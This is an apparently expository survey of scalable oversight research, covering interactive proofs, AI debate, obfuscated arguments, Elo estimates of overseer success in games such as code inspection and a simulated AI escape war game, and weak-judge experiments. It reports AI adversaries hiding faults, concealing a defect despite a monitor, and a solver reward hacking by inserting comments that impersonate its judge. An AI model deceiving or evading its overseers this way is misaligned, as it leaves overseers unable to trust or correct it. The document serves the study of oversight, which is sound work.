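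The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic, because no relabelling can split a hexagon into two separate pieces. For large graphs, the difference may be much harder to see. If two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can show the relabelling as a certificate. If they are not, the verifier could try every relabelling, but a graph with only 20 points has about 2.4 billion billion of them.

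The prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B. She shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the name of the graph that she started from.
3. The verifier compares the reply with her coin and rejects the claim if they disagree.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful prover can always work out which. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess which graph was shuffled, with a 1/2 chance of being right. With a fresh coin flip each round, its chance of passing k rounds is 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

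The protocol works only because the coin is secret. A cheating prover who saw it could give the right reply every time. Unlike a Lean proof, which can convince any number of readers, the record of the conversation can't convince anyone else, since the verifier could have made up both sides of it.

In 1990 Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The theorem means that the questions a polynomial-time verifier can settle by interactive proof (IP) are exactly those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time (PSPACE). PSPACE includes questions that seem far harder than those in NP, such as who wins a board game under perfect play, provided the game's length is polynomial in the size of the board.

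Their sum-check protocol lets a verifier check, with little work, a sum that has too many terms for her to add up. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all 2^n ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for a polynomial in the first variable alone, which gives the sum over all settings of the other variables. She confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then she replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at that number, which is a sum over one fewer variable. After n rounds she has a number for every variable and can check the prover's last value by evaluating the original polynomial herself.

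A prover who lied about the total has to send a false polynomial to match it. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random number from a set of size p exposes the lie with probability at least 1 − d/p. If the false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at that number, the prover can be honest from then on and the lie goes undetected. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a trillion numbers to draw from, a cheater's chance of success over the whole conversation is less than one in three billion.

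### Debate as a proof system

A verifier with two provers can make them check each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two agents see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical matter.

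To see what debate could achieve in principle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that both debaters play optimally. Without debate, the judge can settle only questions in P. If one agent makes one statement, the judge can settle questions in NP, because the statement can serve as a certificate. If a second agent may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that no y refutes?" Each further turn adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE.

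The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take the form "is there a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a move for Alice...", with a quick test at the end. The debate plays out this game. If the answer is yes, Alice can win however Bob plays, and if it is no, Bob can win however Alice plays. The judge sees only one of exponentially many lines of play, but its result gives the answer because each side chose its moves to win. The judge doesn't need to toss coins, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof.

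Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. Alice must also say how many there are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob points to a wrong quarter, and so on. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the count would cover 2^1000 numbers, but the debate would need only about 1,000 steps.

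The judge does not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits she must read when a question depends on a computation by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, the gate's two inputs and its output. This takes 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates, and the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The paper also proves that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle every question that efficient debate can settle.

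These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing resources and that the judge never makes a mistake in her small task. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the relevant facts. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the result.

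### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem they could not fix, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Take a number N that is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 binary digits each. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast, and be practically certain that it isn't. But the test does not reveal N's factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and after about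 300 levels they reach a single number. Bob has one chance in roughly 10^300 of having guessed right every time. Alice can do all this without knowing the factors herself.

In this example the judge could ignore Alice's argument and run the Miller–Rabin test herself. For many questions she has no such shortcut, and must judge a long argument in which Bob insists there is an error but neither debater can point to one. If she accepts such arguments, dishonest debaters win with obfuscated ones, but if she rejects them all, honest debaters lose even when their long arguments are valid.

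The PSPACE theorem remains true, since a debater with unlimited computing power could factor N and find the false claim. The obfuscated arguments problem arises because real debaters may know a claim is false without being able to find the error in the argument for it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. In each round, Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous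 one. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to show that one of these numbers is wrong, but whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point, so a flaw that nobody can locate now gives her almost no advantage.

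An honest Alice can always win if she can answer every subclaim correctly herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument might instead have 100 steps that must all be right. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Mathematical proofs usually have this form, which makes them poorly suited to the protocol. The researchers suggest that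 debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for less exact evidence.

A dishonest Alice loses on average, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can answer her subclaims, so the protocol does not reward obfuscation. It may, however, reject a true claim that lacks a stable argument. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few pieces at a time.

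The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. The proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and in practice training would have to produce a similar strategy without them. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. In the paper's first version, a mistake in the definition of stability invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains their proof.

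### One person and one model

Most people who use a language model have no second model to argue against it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a person who questions a single model can have a guarantee like that of an interactive proof. The claim must be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout the conversation. Each check needs a known upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes it, however the model answers and whatever the two have said before. The person also needs a limit on how often she makes checking mistakes, and must decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

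One example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and she checks one at random, she has at least a 1/50 chance of catching a conflict if there is one, however persuasive the model is. This guarantee is weak. To reduce the chance of missing a single conflict to 5%, she would need about 150 independent random checks, so it would be quicker to check all 50 requirements in order.

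A weak checker learns much more from a test that any wrong answer is likely to fail. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and gives the answer C. In Freivalds' check, the checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, and multiplies A by the result. She then multiplies C by the original list and compares the two answers. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ with probability at least 1/2, so a wrong table passes five checks, with a new random list each time, with probability at most 1/32. For tables with 100 rows and columns, each check takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million to multiply A and B by the standard method.

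More checks are not always better, because a true claim must pass all of them. If, on each check, there is a 98% chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim has about a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 67% chance of passing twenty. Smaller checks help only if they are easy enough that the person makes fewer mistakes overall.

An ordinary conversation with a chatbot rarely meets these conditions. A user who asks "are you sure?" and gets a confident explanation doesn't know how often the model would explain a false claim just as confidently. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. It is useful only to the extent that she can check what it says.

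Some questions have no certificate. If a model estimates a 30% chance of a recession next year, the user can check its figures for past growth and employment, but she can't confirm the 30% from anything available today. Even next year's outcome won't show whether the estimate was right, because a 30% chance is consistent with either outcome.

Questions of taste may have no correct answer. A debater can show that a poem breaks its metre in the third line, but whether it is better than another poem depends on the reader. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Debate can still help the judge notice features of the poem she had missed, but none of the theorems implies that her verdict will be correct.

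A model's intentions may be a matter of fact, but the overseer usually cannot see them. The model can supply a proof that this week's code has no security hole. But a promise never to insert one covers all the code it will write in the future, so to be sure of that promise, the overseer would have to certify the model itself.

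## How the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap grows

An overseer who cannot get proof that a model is trustworthy may have to settle for a good chance of catching it when it misbehaves. Engels and colleagues estimated how that chance depends on the capability gap by having language models play games in which an overseer model tries to stop an adversary model from getting away with misbehavior.

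### Two scores for each model

The researchers recorded how often each overseer beat each adversary. From these results they gave every model two Elo scores per game, E_G for its play as overseer and E_H for its play as adversary. An overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins half its games against an opponent with an equal score, 64% when it leads by 100 points, and 9.1% when it trails by 400.

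To measure general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They expected a plot of game score against general rating, g, to have three parts. Below some rating g₁, a model can't play the game, so its score stays at a floor, E₁. Above g₁, its score rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁). If the slope α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general rating gains 50 in the game. Above a second rating, g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, so its score stops rising.

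They first tried this on a children's counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their scores showed all three parts of the curve, with the upper plateau starting where models discovered the winning strategy.

### Four games

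The four oversight games were less tidy. In Mafia, the overseers were five villagers trying to work out which player was secretly killing them off. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge chose between them, a method that in theory lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. In code inspection, the adversary hid a fault in a working program and the overseer looked for it. In the war game, one model played an AI trying to escape a company's control, another played the company's monitoring system, and a third narrated five simulated months and decided whether the AI had escaped.

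| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Code inspection | Helps the adversary much more than the overseer | 10.0% |
| War game | Helps the overseer, hardly affects the adversary | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, a judge who listens to the debate is barely more accurate than one who tosses a coin. Debate's success rate looks far higher than the rest because a coin toss is right half the time.

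The code game has the most worrying slopes. Stronger adversaries won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, which makes the slopes less alarming.

Because the slopes differ, a gap of 400 does not mean the same thing for every pair of models. On the straight part of the curves, the overseer's lead in game score is

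A + (m_G − m_H)g − m_HΔ

Here m_G and m_H are the overseer's and adversary's slopes, Δ is the gap in general rating, g is the overseer's general rating measured from some reference point, and A is the overseer's lead over an equally capable adversary at that point. In debate, m_H is close to zero, so the size of the gap hardly matters, and a judge does badly mainly because its own rating is low. If both models' general ratings rise by 100 points, the gap stays the same, but the overseer's chances rise in Mafia, debate and the war game and fall in code inspection.

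### Nested oversight

Nested oversight breaks a wide gap into narrower ones. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the model that people want to use. With n equal steps, each overseer faces an adversary only Δ/n points above it. But every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

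Suppose both slopes are 1 and the general gap is 400. The overseer's lead at each step is then A − 400/n, where A is the advantage that the game gives an overseer over an equally capable adversary. The chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400))^(−n)

| Steps | No advantage: each step | No advantage: all steps | 400-point advantage: each step | 400-point advantage: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
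| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.058 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With no built-in advantage, an overseer has less than an even chance at each step, however small the gap. A chain of n steps therefore has less than a 1/2ⁿ chance of success, and adding steps lowers that chance further. With a 400-point advantage, an overseer beats an equally capable adversary ten times in eleven, but its chance falls to 50% against an adversary 400 points more capable. Splitting that gap into two equal steps raises the chance at each step to 76%, which more than makes up for having to win twice. Using three steps raises it only to 82%, which is too little to make up for having to win a third time. At this gap, two steps beat one only if the built-in advantage is more than about 174 points.

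The best number of steps grows with the gap if the game favours the overseer. In an extremely favourable game with slopes of 1, about nine steps are best at a gap of 1,500 points. In code inspection, however, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best at smaller and larger gaps. Overseers start with an advantage in this game, but the adversary's curve is steeper, so the advantage disappears among more capable models. The success rates at a gap of 400 in the first table assume the best number of steps for each game.

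Even if the overseer's built-in advantage in the worked example were 800 points, the best plan would still fail about 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with aviation, where US rules require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour. An overseer would need to lead its adversary by about 2,000 points to get the failure rate of an individual game that low.

The calculation also assumes that an overseer that wins a game ends up with a model it can trust. None of the four games tests this. An overseer that finds a hidden fault has learned that the program's author is untrustworthy, but still has to correct or replace that author before the next step.

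### What the estimates assume

The figures for a gap of 400 come from extending fitted lines past the data. Engels and colleagues used 14 models in early 2025, with chat ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points. The extrapolation also assumes that neither side reaches a plateau. If the adversary reached its upper plateau first, oversight would stop getting harder as the adversary improved. If the overseer plateaued early, strengthening it further wouldn't help. There is reason to expect the line to bend in code inspection, because adversaries that already produce a working fault almost every time can't gain any more by becoming more reliable. They might also start to write subtler faults, which the 2025 models did not.

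A gap of 400 points is very wide by the standards of current models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking in mid-November 2026 with 1527 points, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 39 points behind. If the scale has not shifted since 2025, a model 400 points below the leader would be about as good as the weakest models in the experiments. A company that wanted one model to oversee another could choose a much closer match. The wide gap is more relevant to people overseeing systems far more capable than they are, but that gap can't be measured on this scale because people have no chat rating.

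Chat ratings also don't measure capability very well. IT之家 notes that they reflect users' preferences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh in the same ranking, below Gemini 4 Carbon and level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503 points. But on the benchmark index described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 was first, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Which of these two models an analyst would treat as stronger therefore depends on the measure they use.

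A better general score would not guarantee better oversight either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. For code inspection, the second comparison is surely more useful.

In all four games, the researchers instructed the adversaries to deceive rather than training them to, because they could not retrain the many proprietary models in the study. In the war game, models of all strengths tried similar strategies, which may explain why stronger adversaries did not escape more often. A model trained over a long period to evade oversight might behave quite differently, and planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

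Detecting deception may not be enough when the overseer also has to decide what to do about it. This differs from code inspection, where an overseer wins as soon as it flags the fault. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and had been told to hide it. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it noticed concealment. Buyers who received warnings walked away more often, but the weaker ones often accepted a bad deal anyway. Sellers who knew about the monitor changed their behaviour but still concealed the problem.

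### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances at each step is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. In the worked example with a 400-point advantage, each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time if they are independent. That chance would be 76% if the steps always failed together and 52% if they never did.

Longer chains have more chances for error. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies supervision assembled from several components' answers, gives the example of ten components that are each right on 90% of problems. If their mistakes all fall on the same problems, all ten are right on 90% of problems. If the mistakes are independent, the figure drops to about 35%, and if every mistake falls on a different problem, it could be zero.

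Independence is doubtful for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models of the same family often share systematic biases, which violates the assumption behind such formulas. In nested oversight, the true chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than the formulas predict. When failures fall in the same chains, fewer chains fail overall. But an overseer that shares the adversary's blind spots will probably miss more at each step, so the chances being multiplied may be too high.

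If each overseer sees only what the previous one wrote, adding overseers also cannot recover information that the first one never passed on. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves this for a stack of judges. Nested oversight avoids this limit if each new overseer examines the next model directly, as the players do in the four games.

### Limits that have little to do with capability

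Some oversight tasks are impossible, however capable the overseer is, because it has too little information. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) considers a monitor that reads one conversation and must decide whether an assistant has revealed another customer's data. If the assistant gives a delivery address, the monitor may have no way to know whose it is. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaks and on harmless conversations, can be at most ½ + ½TV. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of conversation differ statistically, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible monitor reaches 60%.

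Xu then tested nine language models as monitors. In the easiest case, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group where an address belonged, and a 20-line program caught every leak. The models averaged 60.9%, and stronger models did not do detectably better than weaker ones. Telling the models what to look for closed 61% of the shortfall. With only nine models, all well behind those of late 2026, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability. Still, the result suggests that better instructions can raise an overseer's score in a particular game without making it more capable in general.

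Later work has so far extended the Elo estimates more than it has checked them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) cites them as empirical findings that lack a principled theory of how to allocate oversight, and proposes such a theory. Coffey and colleagues built on the same framework but tested a different game. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

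### Limiting harm with weaker overseers

An overseer that cannot reliably win such games may still be able to limit how often a stronger agent does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that becomes more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each harmless one.

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One of them is always a safe default, such as doing nothing.
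2. Several weaker overseers score every action. An action's penalty D is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λD, where λ is the current level of caution.
4. After observing the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here α is the highest average rate of harm that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments.

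If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Cancelling one harmful action therefore takes 19 harmless ones. If harm occurs more often than once in 20 actions, λ keeps rising until it reaches a level, λ̄, where the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always picks the default. λ can then only fall, because the default does no harm.

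This gives a guarantee for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. If λ starts at λ₀, and λ₀ is not already far above λ̄, the average harm over the first T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the average can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions, and by about 0.1 points after 10,000.

The overseers only have to score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. They don't have to understand the agent's plans or agree about what it should do. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ̄ is large, so the system takes longer to settle and gives up more useful actions along the way. In the long run, a wider capability gap therefore makes the system less useful, while the rate of harm stays near the target.

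Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time the most thorough one contained a deliberate security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the solutions after seeing only a few of the project's files.

| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
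| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it solved only slightly more problems than the safe default did. The loss in performance was smaller in a text adventure game where a weaker model played each of five overseers. There, a target of 15% cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight.

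Under the method's assumptions, an overseer need not let more harm through as the gap widens. The most demanding assumption is that somebody finds out afterwards whether each action did harm. The researchers knew which solutions had flaws because they had planted them. The guarantee still holds if this feedback contains random errors, and delays only slow the method down, but the guarantee doesn't cover harm that overseers systematically miss. If they notice only half of all harmful actions, the method holds the harm they notice to 5%, but the true rate can be 10%.

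The method also needs a safe default, which a surgeon in mid-operation or a pilot in mid-flight may not have. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls an average. The level of caution rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first harmful action is irreversible.

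## What happens when weaker judges and teachers supervise stronger models

Overman and Bayati's method relies on someone finding out afterwards whether an action did harm. For a medical opinion or a disputed research result, finding out may take years, and until then people may have only a weaker judge's verdict to rely on. Researchers study such verdicts on questions whose answers they already know, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

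The early results conflicted. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found smaller benefits when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence, not from judges checking arguments better. In more recent experiments, the judges see the whole problem but are worse than the debaters at solving it, so the results are more informative about differences in reasoning. Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, whereas most earlier work only tested debate.

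### When a critic helps the judge

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

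The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked something for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
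|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

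Debate clearly helped the first three judges, although a simpler prompt cut the first judge's gain to 7.3 points. With debate, these judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones at almost the same rate. Approving fewer wrong answers matters if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more answers like it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Both conditions held in the first three pairings. Both failed in the last two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because the conditions held or failed together in every pairing, the experiment can't separate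 their effects. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general law.

The gap in problem-solving ability did not predict which judges would benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight, compared with five in eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it gained as much as the first Qwen judge did. A judge that cannot find a puzzle's rule may still be able to apply a proposed rule to one of the examples and see that it fails.

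Most of the benefit of debate came from a single independent critique. Where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or also saw the rebuttals.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. A total of 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment, including consultancy and group discussion.

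| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

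People's 16-point improvement probably overstates how much debate helped them. They started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by about nine points on average. Their final accuracy is more informative, and it shows that their judgments were still far from reliable. Small groups did better, reaching 65.3% when they voted and gave confident members more weight.

The contrast in the paper's title is also too sharp. One model improved significantly, and most of the others had little room to improve, probably because they already knew the facts. Carro and colleagues add that the proprietary judges were close to the debaters in capability, which may partly explain the mixed results. But that can't explain why Gemma, a much weaker model, fell to roughly chance. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap is moderate. The human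 result fits this poorly, since the gap between the participants and the debaters was presumably the widest.

Prior beliefs also mattered. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a false view of the topic, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The judges were told both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, so these figures may partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

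### Advisers who settle their own disagreements

A judge who can't follow a debate might do better if the advisers stopped trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which two advisers start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. On each turn, an adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and answers.

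The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two strong models was initially right. These are the average accuracies of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
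| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| *Better adviser's own first answer* | *64.4%* | *64.9%* |

Disagreement resolution beat debate with both pairs of advisers. But with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges did slightly better when the advisers never spoke to each other. A judge who copied Claude Sonnet 4 every time would have done better still.

For this pair, the result also varied with the judges' strength. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from the conflict itself. These figures compare only the two procedures, so they don't imply that stronger judges would have done better with no advice.

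The procedure suits weak judges because it leaves them almost nothing to decide. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Sometimes that answer was wrong because one adviser had persuaded the other to abandon the correct one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest. If they weren't, a judge who accepts whatever they agree on would have no protection.

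### What the judge needs

To benefit from opposing arguments, a judge needs some way to test the claim without trusting the speaker. If the claim is that a program works, the judge may only need to trace what the program does with a critic's counterexample.

When the capability gap is wide, the arguments can contain steps that the judge can't test. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B was right after only 41% to 52% of debates, depending on the subject and the debaters. One of the two debaters was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have done about as well. The Elo-based estimates of Engels and colleagues also put debate close to chance when the gap is wide. But Gemini 3 Flash still checked the arguments on puzzles that it usually couldn't solve, while gpt-oss-20B stopped checking even though it was almost as good at programming as its debater.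 An overseer should therefore test whether the judge can and does check the relevant arguments, instead of relying on the gap in general scores.

### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that performs well on ordinary answers may do badly once a model has trained against it, because the model can learn to reward hack, which means finding answers that earn a high reward without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the fraction that were favourable.

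Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The debate version added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward was one minus the solver's. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a model trained on the correct answers. This gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. Without an answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that requires stopping training at the peak would be hard to use.

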